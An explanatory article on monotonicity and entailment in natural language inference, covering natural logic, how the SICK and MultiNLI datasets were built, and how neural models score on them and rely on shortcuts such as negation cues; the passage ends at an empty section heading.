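# Monotonicity and entailment in neural language inference: what the SICK and MultiNLI benchmarks test and where models fail

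## What is language inference, and how does monotonicity decide what follows?

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding how the truth of one sentence bears on the truth of another. Researchers use it to test whether a program has worked out what a sentence means. The program takes a premise as true and chooses one of three labels for how a second sentence, the hypothesis, relates to it. Older papers call this task "recognizing textual entailment". SICK and MultiNLI are two standard collections of premise-hypothesis pairs. SICK has short, plain sentences, and MultiNLI has text from many kinds of writing and speech.

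Take the premise "A woman is slicing an onion in her kitchen".

- Entailment means that the hypothesis must be true: "A woman is slicing a vegetable."
- Contradiction means that it must be false: "Nobody is slicing an onion."
- Neutral means that it may be either: "The woman is making soup."

People usually write these pairs by hand. To build MultiNLI, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, gave crowdworkers a line of text and asked for one sentence that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. The workers were to go by the line and "what you know about the world", which lets in conclusions that the premise does not guarantee.

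### Strict and loose entailment

Under the strict standard, a premise entails a hypothesis only if the hypothesis is true in every situation where the premise is true. For *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?*, Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2019) showed their annotators a definition of this kind. Ido Dagan and colleagues, who ran the early public competitions in textual entailment, introduced the looser standard. Under it, a text entails a hypothesis if a typical reader would infer from the text that the hypothesis is most probably true.

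The two standards give different answers even on ordinary sentences. Korman, Mack and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Textual Entailment*, discuss the premise "Most of the passengers in the crash last year survived" and the hypothesis that some passengers died. A reader will infer the deaths, since a writer who knew that everyone had lived would have said so. But "most survived" is also true when all survived, so the right label under the strict standard is neutral. Background knowledge can also make the two standards differ. Any reader told that there are Algerians in Paris will conclude that there are Algerians in France, but the strict entailment fails because Paris could come to belong to another country.

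Some strict entailments are not loose entailments. A self-contradictory premise strictly entails every sentence, and a handful of axioms strictly entail theorems that no ordinary reader would derive from them. Korman and colleagues reject both as textual entailments. They also object to the word "probably" in the definition by Dagan and colleagues. From "John entered a million-ticket raffle" a reader may infer that John probably lost, but the text does not establish that he did. They propose instead that a typical reader must be justified in inferring the hypothesis outright.

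Added context can cancel a loose entailment but not a strict one. For example, "Bill is so responsible" supports the conclusion that Bill is responsible, but not if the previous sentence says he forgot his alarm again. Logicians call a logic "monotonic" when adding premises never cancels a conclusion. This differs from the monotonicity of positions inside a sentence.

Monotonicity in this second sense yields strict entailments. Readers would draw most of these inferences themselves, but not all. If there are dogs, "Every dog barked" strictly entails "Some dog barked", but many readers will hesitate to draw this inference because "some" suggests "not all". A model can therefore lose marks for giving the strictly correct answer on a pair labelled by a looser standard.

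### Upward, downward and non-monotone contexts

The formal account treats a noun as the set of things it applies to. Every dog is an animal, so the set of dogs is a subset of the set of animals, written dog ⊆ animal. "Dog" is the hyponym, the more specific word, and "animal" is the hypernym, the more general one. The same relation holds between verbs. Whoever kisses something also touches it, so kiss ⊆ touch. Adding a modifier usually makes a phrase more specific, as in brown dog ⊆ dog.

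Now take a sentence with a gap in it, such as "Some ___ barked", and write f(A) for the sentence that results from putting A in the gap. With ⇒ for strict entailment, the gap is

- an upward context if A ⊆ B always gives f(A) ⇒ f(B);
- a downward context if A ⊆ B always gives f(B) ⇒ f(A);
- a non-monotone context if neither holds in general.

"Some dog barked" entails "Some animal barked", so the gap after "some" is upward. Icard and Moss (2014), in *Recent Progress on Monotonicity*, state the idea for functions between any two ordered domains, so it also applies to functions from school algebra. The functions 7 + x and 2ˣ preserve order because a larger x gives a larger result. The function −x reverses order. The absolute value |x| does neither, because the effect of raising x depends on whether x was negative.

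The words that set these directions are called operators, and the best-studied operators are determiners such as "every" and "no". A determiner takes two arguments. In "Every dog barked", the first is "dog" and the second is "barked". The directions below come from Icard and Moss, and each is listed next to the meaning it can be derived from.

| Determiner | Meaning, for first argument A and second argument B | First argument | Second argument |
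|---|---|---|---|
| every | A ⊆ B | downward | upward |
| some | A and B share at least one member | upward | upward |
| no | A and B share no member | downward | downward |
| not every | some member of A lies outside B | upward | downward |
| most | more members of A lie inside B than outside it | non-monotone | upward |
| exactly n | A and B share n members | non-monotone | non-monotone |

"Every A is B" means that all of A lies inside B, so any part of A also lies inside B, and all of A lies inside any set that contains B. If six of ten dogs bark and the four silent ones are the only schnauzers, "Most dogs bark" is true but "Most schnauzers bark" is false. If the only other animals are thirty silent cats, "Most animals bark" is also false, so the first argument of "most" can't safely be replaced with either a narrower or a broader term. The second argument is upward because widening B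 can only move members of A from outside B to inside it. With "exactly", both arguments fail in both directions. "Exactly one man ran quickly" doesn't entail "Exactly one man ran", because others may have run slowly. The reverse also fails, because the one man who ran may have been jogging.

Specialists disagree on some entries, such as "few". Icard and Moss mark its first argument as non-monotone, whereas Yanaka and colleagues list it as downward in both arguments. Both classifications are defensible because "few" has two readings. If "few dogs bark" means that a small number of dogs bark, it follows that few poodles bark. If it means that a small proportion of dogs bark, this does not follow, because every poodle might be among the dogs that bark. Anyone who uses such a table to derive correct answers must first choose a reading, and a model that uses the other reading will lose points.

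Besides determiners, Yanaka and colleagues list other words that create downward contexts: "not" and "never", verbs such as "deny" and "avoid", adverbs such as "rarely", the preposition "without", and "if" and "when". Some English words, such as "any" and "ever", appear mostly in these contexts, so linguists have long used them as rough detectors of downward positions. For example, "No one found any evidence" is grammatical, but "Everyone found any evidence" is not. The test is imperfect because "any" also appears in questions.

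### Marking the directions in a whole sentence

Medieval logicians already described which terms in a sentence can be replaced with more specific ones and which with more general ones, as van Benthem (2007) recounts in *A Brief History of Natural Logic*. But they lacked a reliable method for sentences in which one operator sits inside another. Van Benthem proposed such a method in 1986, and Sanchez Valencia (1991) worked it out in full in *Studies on Natural Logic and Categorial Grammar*.

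Both belong to the natural logic programme, which derives entailments from the words and grammatical structure of sentences without first translating them into formulas. This approach can require far fewer inference rules. Patrick Suppes's earlier proof system for a fragment of English needed about 75, but Sanchez Valencia observed that a common pattern underlies them: a term in an upward position can be replaced with one that covers more, and a term in a downward position with one that covers less.

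Van Benthem's procedure determines the monotonicity of each position in a sentence by starting from the whole sentence and working down to its words. In Icard and Moss's version, the steps are as follows.

1. Parse the sentence into a tree, so that each operator stands next to the phrases it applies to.
2. Give the whole sentence the sign +.
3. Move down the tree. An operator keeps the sign of the phrase it heads. Its argument receives that sign multiplied by the operator's own marking for that argument: + for upward, − for downward, a dot for non-monotone.
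4. Multiply as in arithmetic, so that two minuses make a plus. Anything multiplied by the dot gives the dot.

The sentence "Every child kissed a dog" has two operators, "every" and "a", and "a" behaves like "some". The whole sentence starts with +. "Child" is the first argument of "every", so its sign is + × − = −, which makes it downward (child ↓). "Kissed a dog" is the second argument, so its sign is + × + = +, and the verb "kissed" has the same sign (kissed ↑). "Dog" is an argument of "a", so its sign is multiplied by + again and stays upward (dog ↑).

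Now put "not" in front. "Not" has the marking −, so the rest of the sentence starts from − instead of +, and every direction changes. "Child" becomes − × − = +, an upward position again, while "kissed" and "dog" become downward. Substituting words and reading off the labels gives:

| Change to the premise | "Every child kissed a dog" | "Not every child kissed a dog" |
|---|---|---|
| child → toddler | entailment | neutral |
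| child → person | neutral | entailment |
| kissed → touched | entailment | neutral |
| kissed → gently kissed | neutral | entailment |
| dog → animal | entailment | neutral |
| dog → poodle | neutral | entailment |

The same six changes receive opposite labels in the two columns, although the premises differ by one word. A program that has learned only that "dog" can safely be replaced with "animal" will label dog → animal correctly in the first column and incorrectly in the second. A replacement in the wrong direction produces neutral here, never contradiction. For example, if every child kissed a dog, every person may or may not have done so.

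A phrase can lie under several operators. In an example from Icard and Moss, "No aardvark without a keen sense of smell can find food", the phrase "keen sense of smell" lies under "a" (+), "without" (−) and "no" (−). The product of these signs is +, so the sentence still holds if "keen" is dropped, and it entails "No aardvark without a sense of smell can find food".

The same words in the same order can have more than one tree. Van Benthem's example is "No mortal man can slay every dragon". On its usual reading, nobody can slay all the dragons. "Dragon" then lies under both "no" and "every", and the two minuses make its position upward, so if dragons are animals, it follows that no mortal man can slay every animal. On a more strained reading, each dragon is such that no man can slay it. "Every" is then outermost, so "dragon" lies under only one minus and its position is downward.

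If a position is marked with a dot in the multiplication table, nothing inside it has a direction. In "Most children who own no dog smiled", "no" would otherwise make "dog" downward, but the whole phrase "children who own no dog" is the first argument of "most", so none of its words has a direction. In "Most dogs hit no cat", only "dogs" loses its direction. *Monotonicity in Natural Language Inference* (Moss, 2019) marks "hit" and "cat" there as downward, because both are in the second argument of "most".

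### Exclusion and contradiction

Containment between sets can separate entailment from neutral, but it cannot identify contradiction. For example, "Stimpy is a cat" rules out "Stimpy is a dog", although neither "cat" nor "dog" is more general than the other. Bill MacCartney and Christopher Manning filled this gap, first in *Modeling Semantic Containment and Exclusion in Natural Language Inference* (2008) and then more fully in *An extended model of natural logic* (2009). They define seven basic relations between two expressions x and y. Exactly one relation holds for any pair, assuming neither expression is empty or applies to everything.

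| Relation | Condition | Example | Label, if x is the premise and y the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| equivalence | same set | couch, sofa | entailment |
| forward entailment | x is a proper part of y | crow, bird | entailment |
| reverse entailment | y is a proper part of x | European, French | neutral |
| negation | no overlap, and together they cover everything | human, nonhuman | contradiction |
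| alternation | no overlap, and something lies outside both | cat, dog | contradiction |
| cover | overlap, and together they cover everything | animal, nonhuman | neutral |
| independence | all other cases | hungry, hippo | neutral |

The relations apply to whole sentences if we treat each sentence as the set of situations in which it is true. Two sentences contradict each other when no situation is in both sets.

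MacCartney and Manning change the premise into the hypothesis one edit at a time. They find the relation that each edit creates between the words, adjust it for any operators that apply there, such as "not", and join the resulting relations in sequence. In their example, the premise "Stimpy is a cat" becomes "Stimpy is not a poodle". Replacing "cat" with "dog" gives alternation, which alone would make the label contradiction. Inserting "not" gives negation. Alternation joined with negation gives forward entailment, because every cat is a non-dog. Replacing "dog" with the more specific "poodle" also gives forward entailment, because "not" has created a downward context. The premise therefore entails the hypothesis, even though one is affirmative, the other is negative, and the two nouns exclude each other.

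Negation often comes from the determiner rather than the word "not". "Some" and "no" stand in the negation relation, so exactly one of "No animals bark" and "Some animals bark" is true. Bowman (2013), in *Can recursive neural tensor networks learn logical reasoning?*, changes "animals" to "dogs" in the second sentence. The resulting claim, "Some dogs bark", is more specific, and "No animals bark" still contradicts it.

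Exclusion between words does not always carry over to the sentences that contain them. "Early" excludes "late", and "Everyone was early" contradicts "Everyone was late". But "Someone was early" and "Someone was late" are compatible, because different people may be involved. In MacCartney and Manning's terms, the second argument of "every" preserves alternation, while that of "some" reduces it to independence. A model that answers "contradiction" whenever two sentences contain opposites will mislabel the "someone" pair.

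The method has limits, which its inventors describe. It mostly handles one premise at a time. It cannot derive "Some birds do not fly" from "Not all birds fly", an elementary step in standard logic. Each join can also lose information. When MacCartney and Manning joined relations drawn at random, it took about five joins on average before nothing was known about the pair. Several groups have nonetheless written programs that apply natural logic to benchmark sentences.

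These inferences also depend on word meanings that the rules do not supply. Moss asks his audience about the pair "A flute is being played by a girl" and "There is no woman playing a flute". If girls count as women, the label is contradiction. If "woman" means an adult, the label is neutral, because a girl playing a flute leaves open whether any woman is playing one. The operators are the same under both readings.

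### Neural models of inference

Most systems now tested on NLI are neural networks, which have no hand-written direction tables and must learn how words like "every" and "without" affect inference from text and examples. There is some reason to expect this to work. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026), in *Cognitive Thermometers*, describe experiments in which they trained networks to judge whether a quantifier was true of a situation. The networks learned upward "at least 4" and downward "at most 3" reliably faster than the non-monotone "at least 6 or at most 2". Bowman trained a small network on about 12,000 constructed pairs with a tiny vocabulary. It reached perfect accuracy on inference patterns from its training data and handled many, though not all, of the new ones. Those were controlled conditions, with the parse supplied and the words unambiguous.

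Most work on ordinary sentences uses either fine-tuned encoders or large language models (LLMs). An encoder, such as BERT or RoBERTa, first learns general patterns of language by predicting missing words in a large body of text. Researchers then train it on labelled NLI pairs, adding a small classifier that gives a probability to each of the three labels. The BERT model that Yanaka and colleagues tested, for example, was trained on Wikipedia and a collection of books, then on MultiNLI and SNLI, an older corpus of the same design. An LLM generates text and can do many other tasks. Researchers usually test it by prompting, without training it on the benchmark. They give it the premise, the hypothesis and an instruction, and take the label from its reply. An encoder therefore learns how strictly a benchmark defines entailment from the labelled examples, while an LLM has to infer this from the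 wording of the prompt or use its default interpretation.

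## How was SICK built, and which inferences does it contain?

SICK stands for "Sentences Involving Compositional Knowledge". Marelli, Menini and colleagues (2014) introduced it in *A SICK cure for the evaluation of compositional distributional semantic models* to test compositional meaning, the part of a sentence's meaning that comes from how its words combine. "The turtle is following the fish" and "The fish is following the turtle" contain the same words, so they differ in meaning only because those words are combined differently.

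The team designed SICK for compositional distributional models. A distributional model represents each word as a list of numbers that summarises which other words appear near it in a large body of text. A compositional distributional model combines these lists into one list for a whole phrase or sentence. *SemEval-2014 Task 1* (Marelli, Bentivogli and colleagues, 2014), the report on the competition that first used SICK, explains why the existing tests did not suit such models. The tests written for these models had a few hundred very short sentences with a fixed structure. The larger textual entailment collections had more natural sentences, but labelling a pair often required recognising a name, an idiom or a fact about the world, so a wrong answer might mean only that the program lacked that knowledge. Those collections also did not often include negation, the scope of operators or the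 switch between active and passive.

SICK leaves out names, idioms and encyclopaedic facts, such as who is president of the United States. It keeps general knowledge about kinds of things, such as the fact that a bride and a groom form a couple. Monotonicity inferences depend on this kind of knowledge.

### From captions to sentence pairs

The team built SICK from descriptions of photographs and short video clips. They drew 750 photographs from a set with five descriptions per photograph and took two descriptions of each. They also drew 750 pairs from a set of paired descriptions of video clips. Two descriptions of the same scene tend to overlap in meaning without being identical, which makes them a good starting point for inference.

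The team then normalised the captions by removing or simplifying anything outside the scope of the test, such as names, dates, numbers and multiword expressions. Next, they used rules to expand each normalised caption into up to three new sentences: one with a similar meaning, one with a contradictory or strongly contrasting meaning, and one with mostly the same words but a different meaning. Finally, they paired the sentences. Their example starts from two captions about a turtle.

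| Step | First caption | Second caption |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A sea turtle is hunting for fish | The turtle followed the fish |
| Normalised | A sea turtle is hunting for fish | The turtle is following the fish |
| Expanded: similar meaning | A sea turtle is hunting for food | The turtle is following the red fish |
| Expanded: contrasting meaning | A sea turtle is not hunting for fish | The turtle isn't following the fish |
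| Expanded: same words, different meaning | A fish is hunting for a turtle in the sea | The fish is following the turtle |

Normalisation changed only the tense of "followed" here. The team then matched the two normalised captions with each other and each of them with all six expanded sentences, giving 13 pairs. Six of these match a caption with a rewritten version of itself. Another six match a caption with a rewritten version of the other caption, so their wording differs more. Some captions gave fewer pairs because rearranging their words produced nonsense. The team also added pairs of unrelated sentences, drawn at random from different scenes.

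### What each rewriting rule tests

The table lists the main expansion rules with the frequencies Marelli and colleagues report. The last column shows how the definitions of upward and downward contexts apply to each rule.

| Rule | Frequency | Example | Monotonicity inference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a word with a synonym or similar word | 865 | fish → food | upward, if the new word is more general |
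| Add a modifier | 294 | the fish → the red fish | upward, from the longer sentence to the shorter |
| Switch active and passive | 303 | a man is playing a guitar → a guitar is being played by a man | no, the meaning stays the same |
| Change a quantifier | 272 | the turtle → a turtle | upward, if the new quantifier is weaker |
| Insert or remove a negation | 422 | is following → isn't following | no, this tests exclusion |
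| Change a determiner to its opposite | 648 | a girl is dancing → there is no girl dancing | no, this tests exclusion |
| Replace a word with its semantic opposite | 974 | near a barrel → far from a barrel | no, this tests exclusion |
| Scramble the words | 380 | the turtle is following the fish → the fish is following the turtle | no, this tests who did what |

Captions mostly report that something is present or happening, using determiners such as "the" and "a", and both arguments of these determiners are upward contexts. A typical example comes from Hu, Chen and colleagues (2019), whose program *MonaLog* labels SICK pairs using monotonicity rules. The premise is "A schoolgirl with a black bag is on a crowded train", and the hypothesis replaces "schoolgirl" with "girl". Every schoolgirl is a girl, so the premise entails the hypothesis. Swapping the two sentences changes the label to neutral.

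Modifiers follow the same pattern. "The turtle is following the red fish" entails "The turtle is following the fish", but the shorter sentence does not guarantee that the fish is red. Quantifiers can also be ranked from stronger to weaker. Hu and colleagues' program orders them as "every", "most", "many", "several" and "some", and it treats "the" as more specific than "a". "The turtle is following the fish" therefore entails "A turtle is following the fish", just as "schoolgirl" can be replaced by "girl".

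These replacements give entailment in only one direction, while synonyms and passives give it in both. Hu and colleagues mention an earlier check of 1,513 SICK pairs in which the first sentence entails the second, but the second neither entails nor contradicts the first. These make up more than half of the pairs labelled entailment. Not all are single-word replacements, since a whole phrase can also be removed, but upward inference clearly makes up a large part of the dataset.

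Downward inference is scarce in SICK, mostly because of how the sentences were paired. "No turtle is following the fish" entails "No sea turtle is following the fish", but such a pair needs a negative word in both sentences. Captions are nearly always affirmative because they describe what someone saw in a picture. The expansion rules create many negative sentences, but the team paired expanded sentences only with normalised captions, so a sentence that gained a "no" or a "not" is almost always paired with an affirmative one. "Every" would also create a downward context in its first argument, but people describing a photograph have little reason to write "every man".

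Some contradictions depend on which noun is negated. "A sea turtle is hunting" contradicts "No turtle is hunting", because sea turtles are turtles. "A turtle is hunting" does not contradict "No sea turtle is hunting", because the turtle may be of another kind. Judging both pairs by their meaning requires working out which noun is more general and recognizing that "no" reverses the direction of entailment. But a program that labels every pair containing "no" a contradiction also gets the first pair right, so only pairs like the second can reveal this shortcut.

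Researchers who build logic-based programs have valued this mix of rules. *Acquisition of Phrase Correspondences using Natural Deduction Proofs* (2018) notes that SICK combines quantifiers, negation, "and" and "or" with knowledge of words and phrases, while FraCaS, an older collection of logic problems, has complex quantifiers but needs no knowledge of word meanings. The word knowledge SICK requires is fairly simple, though. *Combining Axiom Injection and Knowledge Base Completion for Efficient Natural Language Inference* (2018), which is about supplying such programs with word relations, finds SICK suitable for testing negation and quantification but not complex lexical inference, and adds 58 harder problems of its own.

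### Ten judgements for each pair

Ten crowdworkers judged each pair, five with the sentences in one order and five in the reverse order. They decided whether one sentence entailed or contradicted the other and rated how closely related the two meanings were on a scale from 1 to 5. The average of the ten ratings became the gold relatedness score.

Marelli and colleagues assigned the inference labels by majority vote among crowdworkers, with a different requirement for each relation. Entailment can hold in only one direction, so that label needed at least three of five votes with the first sentence as the premise. If one sentence contradicts another, the second also contradicts the first, so a contradiction label needed at least three of five votes in each order.

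Marelli, Menini and colleagues (2014) report in *The SICK (Sentences Involving Compositional Knowledge) dataset for relatedness and entailment* that the public release contains 9,840 pairs: 5,595 neutral pairs (57%), 2,821 entailments (29%) and 1,424 contradictions (14%). They also provide a version that records which expansion rule produced each pair, so researchers can measure accuracy for each rule.

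The labels are closely tied to the relatedness ratings. Adding together the training and test figures of Marelli and colleagues gives the following counts.

| Average relatedness | Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1 | 0 | 922 |
| 2 to 3 | 2 | 118 | 1,253 |
| 3 to 4 | 136 | 994 | 2,742 |
| 4 to 5 | 2,682 | 312 | 678 |

About 95% of entailments have a human rating of 4 or higher. A program that answered "entailment" for every pair rated 4 or higher and "neutral" for the rest would label 77.5% of the test pairs correctly, without finding any contradictions or considering the direction of any inference. Programs don't have the human ratings, but one that estimates similarity well can get much of the same benefit.

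This strategy fails on the 678 neutral pairs with high relatedness ratings, and they are the natural place to look for replacements in the wrong direction. In one SICK pair, the first sentence is "A person in a black jacket is doing tricks on a motorbike" and the second replaces "person" with "man". The pair's relatedness score is 4.9, close to the maximum, but under the strict standard the first sentence does not entail the second, because the rider could be a woman.

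### The SemEval-2014 competition

SICK first appeared in SemEval, a series of competitions for programs that analyse language. Twenty-one teams took part, 18 of them in the inference task. The organisers split the data into 4,934 pairs for training and development and 4,906 for testing.

They also measured simple baselines. A program that always answers "neutral", the most common label, scored 56.7%. Another counted the words that appeared in both sentences and chose a label using thresholds set on the training data. It scored 56.2%, no better than always answering "neutral". Pairs such as the two about the turtle and the fish had succeeded in making a count of shared words useless on its own.

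The best competitor, Illinois-LH, reached 84.6%, and four others came within about three percentage points of it. The median was about 77%, whereas it had never passed 62% in the first five textual entailment competitions. The organisers suggested that SICK was easier because its sentences were more controlled and posed purely linguistic problems.

Composition contributed less to these scores than the organisers had hoped. UNAL-NLP came third with 83.1% and did not compose meanings, although it had a special feature for negation. haLF, which relied on composition alone, scored 69.4%. The Illinois-LH team tested a method that represented a sentence by multiplying its word representations, but it failed to capture contradiction.

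The organisers concluded that success in SICK's inference task depended too heavily on spotting negations and opposites. According to the Illinois-LH team, checking for negative words alone found 86.4% of the contradictions, and combining word overlap with antonyms found 83.6% of the neutral pairs and 82.6% of the entailments. The organisers called this approach very brittle and traced it to the expansion rules. If they had also sometimes added a negation to the scrambled sentences, negative words would have been a less reliable sign of contradiction.

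The team used semantic opposites 974 times, almost as often as the two rules that add or remove a negative word combined (1,070). If the 86.4% figure holds for the whole dataset, only about 190 contradictions contain no negative word, so most pairs with semantic opposites must have received another label. Two examples from Hu and colleagues were originally labelled neutral. One pairs a truck going down a hill with a truck going up a hill, and the other pairs two girls lying on the ground with two girls sitting on the ground.

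Annotators have a logical reason to hesitate over such pairs, because the two sentences may be about different trucks or different girls, just as "Someone was early" and "Someone was late" may be about different people. Under that reading, neutral is correct even though the words exclude each other. "There is no truck going down a hill" rules out every truck, so that reading isn't available. The two kinds of contrast therefore differ in more than the presence of a negative word, and a program can exploit the difference without understanding it.

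Two years later, the organisers re-examined the results in *SICK through the SemEval glasses* (Bentivogli, Bernardi and colleagues, 2016). They found that many systems were quite sensitive to the proportions of the different types of pair. The systems also did worse when sentences had more complex words or grammar, even though this complexity didn't affect human judgements. Systems that relied more on composition seemed to cope better with changed proportions, but the organisers thought this needed further confirmation. An accuracy of 84.6% therefore depends partly on SICK's mix of pairs.

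### Scores since 2014

Neural networks only slightly outperformed the 2014 winner. Hu and colleagues list 87.1% for a neural network that Yin and Schütze published in 2017, and their own BERT model averaged 86.7% over six runs. *Logical Reasoning with Span-Level Predictions for Interpretable and Robust NLI Models* (Stacey, Dubossarsky and colleagues, 2022) reports an average of 85.5% for BERT over five runs. Pretraining on a huge body of text therefore added only one or two points to what teams had achieved in 2014 with hand-picked features. Errors in SICK's labels account for some of the remaining gap to 100%, since even a program that reasoned perfectly would lose points on them.

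The best three-way score that Stacey and colleagues list is 90.3%, from *NeuralLog* (2021), a program that combines monotonicity rules with neural networks, by Chen, Gao and Moss. They tested it on 4,927 pairs from a slightly larger version of the dataset, so the comparison with the other scores is close but not exact.

Torres-Moreno, Hermosillo-Valadez and Reig-Alamillo (2026), in *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment*, cite a much higher figure of 98% for RoBERTa, but on an easier version of SICK without the neutral pairs. Always answering "entailment" would score 66% on this version, and a search for negative words would find most of the contradictions. The hard decision in monotonicity is between entailment and neutral, and this version removes it. Torres-Moreno and colleagues' own model, which uses 17 interpretable features, scored 96% without the neutral pairs and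 83% with them.

LLMs prompted without training on SICK have scored in the same range as BERT. *Semantic Abstraction for Natural Language Inference* (Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez, 2026) tested six small open models on random samples of 600 pairs, 200 for each label. The best, Google's gemma2, averaged 85.5%, and the weakest averaged 67.0%. Larger models did not always do better. Microsoft's phi3:medium scored 74.0%, while the smaller phi3 scored 83.4%. These samples have a much smaller share of neutral pairs than the full test set, and results from models that run on a single graphics card are weak evidence about the strongest current ones.

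Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez then gave the models relations between the words in each pair, taken from ConceptNet, a public database. They sorted the relations into four groups: equivalent or more general, opposite, more specific, and unrelated. They prompted the model once with each group and combined the four answers with a decision tree. This raised gemma2 to 89.2%. They argue that the word relations filled gaps in the models' knowledge. But a majority vote over the same four answers did about as well as the plain prompt, or worse. The decision tree had also learned from labelled SICK pairs, so part of the gain may come from learning how SICK's annotators tended to label.

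A model trained on SICK does not easily generalize to other text. When Stacey and colleagues trained BERT on only 1,000 SICK pairs, it correctly labelled 81% of SICK's test pairs but about 40% of MultiNLI pairs. Random guessing would get about 33% of the MultiNLI pairs right.

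## How was MultiNLI built, and how much monotonicity does it contain?

MultiNLI, the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus, has about 433,000 pairs, about 44 times as many as SICK. Its premises come from novels, government reports, phone calls and other existing sources, and crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses without following rewriting rules. The design comes from an older corpus, SNLI, which used captions, as SICK did.

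### SNLI, the caption-based predecessor

Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) introduced SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* because existing collections were too small to train neural networks. SNLI has 570,152 sentence pairs. About 2,500 workers read photograph captions without the photographs and wrote three new captions for each caption, one for each label.

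The instructions included a worked example that starts from "Two dogs are running through a field."

- Definitely true: "There are animals outdoors."
- Might be true: "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
- Definitely false: "The pets are sitting on a couch."

The true caption replaces "dogs" with a more general word, and the possible one replaces it with a more specific word. Monotonicity predicts these labels for an upward context. Workers who followed the example would write many such pairs, but they had no reason to write pairs in which "no" or "every" reverses the direction of entailment.

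The photograph also helped workers decide whether two sentences describe the same thing. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both are about the same boat. SICK's annotators often chose neutral for such pairs, as with the trucks going up and down a hill. Bowman and colleagues saw problems with any fixed rule. If annotators never assume a shared event, only sweeping claims can contradict each other, but if they always assume one, a sentence about a Supreme Court appointment contradicts a sentence about someone's lunch. With one photograph in mind, a worker could safely assume that "the dog" was the same dog throughout.

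But captions limit what a corpus can test. Williams and colleagues observed that SNLI contains very little about time, belief or possibility, and that the best models were already within a few percentage points of human accuracy on it, so they built MultiNLI to be harder and more varied than SNLI.

### Ten genres and five labels

Nine of the ten genres come from the Open American National Corpus, a free collection of American speech and writing. The team compiled the tenth, fiction, from works by Isaac Asimov, Agatha Christie and others. Only five genres appear in the training data.

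| In training, development and test sets | In development and test sets only |
|---|---|
| fiction | the 9/11 Commission's report |
| government documents | face-to-face conversations |
| articles from *Slate* magazine | fundraising letters |
| telephone conversations | non-fiction from Oxford University Press |
| travel guides | short posts about linguistics |

The training set has 392,702 pairs. The development and test sets have 20,000 each, with 2,000 from every genre. In both, pairs from the left-hand column make up the "matched" half and those from the right-hand column the "mismatched" half, which is meant to show how well a model performs on unfamiliar kinds of text.

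The two halves have been about equally hard for models. The strongest model that Williams and colleagues tested scored 72.3% on matched pairs and 72.1% on mismatched ones. The gap has stayed small, although they expected it to widen as models fitted the training genres more closely. In *Generalized Quantifiers as a Source of Error in Multilingual NLU Benchmarks* (Cui, Hershcovich and Søgaard, 2022), the encoder RoBERTa scored 89.5% and 89.4%.

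The 387 workers who wrote and checked MultiNLI worked from a line of text, with no photograph to refer to. The team wrote five versions of the instructions to suit different genres. Workers wrote one hypothesis for each of the three labels, so the labels are almost equally common. Four other workers then labelled each development and test pair, giving it five labels including the writer's own. The gold label is the one that at least three of the five workers chose. In 1.8% of these pairs no label had three votes, and standard evaluations leave them out. Training pairs have only the writer's intended label.

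Individual labels matched the gold label 88.7% of the time, almost the same rate as in SNLI (89.0%). This surprised the team, who had expected more disagreement about whether two abstract sentences concern the same event. They had asked workers to write a sentence that was definitely incorrect "about the situation or event in the line", wording that may lead workers to assume a shared event. A program that applies the strict standard of entailment would therefore tend to label pairs like the two boats neutral where MultiNLI's workers intended contradiction.

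MultiNLI's premises average 22.3 words, compared with 14.1 in SNLI, and the longest has 401. Only 0.9% of its hypotheses result from deleting words from the premise, and only 1.2% from adding, replacing or moving a single word. SICK's rules produced many such small edits, where monotonicity is easiest to isolate because nothing else changes.

Monotonicity can still contribute to a looser rewrite. One premise in the 9/11 genre reads "At 8:34, the Boston Center controller received a third transmission from American 11". The hypothesis replaces "received" with the synonym "got" and drops the time. Dropping the time is an upward inference because it makes the claim more general.

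### Accuracy by linguistic phenomenon

Williams and colleagues measured how often certain kinds of words appear in the development pairs and how well three neural networks handled the pairs that contain them. The table gives a selection of their findings. The last column shows the results for ESIM, the strongest of the three, which compares the two sentences word by word.

| Phenomenon | Share of SNLI pairs | Share of MultiNLI pairs | Most common label in MultiNLI | ESIM accuracy on MultiNLI |
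|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 100% | 100% | entailment, 35% | 72% |
| Quantifiers ("all", "few", "some") | 33% | 63% | contradiction, 36% | 73% |
| Negation | 5% | 31% | contradiction, 48% | 75% |
| Conditionals ("if") | 4% | 15% | neutral, 35% | 73% |
| Comparatives and superlatives | 3% | 17% | neutral, 39% | 69% |
| Belief verbs ("know", "think") | under 1% | 19% | entailment, 34% | 71% |
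| Discourse markers ("however", "despite") | under 1% | 14% | neutral, 34% | 70% |
| Sentences of more than 20 words | under 1% | 5% | entailment, 42% | 76% |

MultiNLI is much richer than SNLI in words that affect monotonicity. ESIM did slightly better than average on negation, quantifiers and conditionals, but this doesn't show that it had learned how these words work. The weakest of the three networks also did better on negation (67%) than overall (65%), even though it represents a sentence as the sum of its word representations and so has no information about which words fall under a "not". Williams and colleagues suggest that the models were using negation as a sign of contradiction. Such cues are common in MultiNLI. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that a simple classifier gets about 53% of the labels right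 from the hypothesis alone.

Cui and colleagues made a narrower count, using grammatical patterns to search only the hypotheses for 11 kinds of quantifier, such as "some", "all", "most" and exact numbers. They found quantifiers in 7.9% of matched and 7.5% of mismatched development hypotheses. BERT and RoBERTa, trained on MultiNLI and three other NLI datasets, were mostly a little less accurate on pairs with these hypotheses than overall. The largest drop was RoBERTa's on matched pairs, from 89.5% to 85.4%.

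The rarer quantifiers appear too seldom in MultiNLI's development set for firm conclusions. "Few" appears in only 14 matched and 15 mismatched hypotheses, which can't show whether a model understands it. BERT scored 78.6% on the matched ones and RoBERTa 85.7%, a difference of one correct answer (11 against 12). Some of the "few" hypotheses may not be downward monotone, since the example Cui and colleagues give for this category contains "a few", which behaves like "some". "Most" appears in 35 matched and 39 mismatched hypotheses, which provide only weak evidence.

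### How often the label depends on monotonicity

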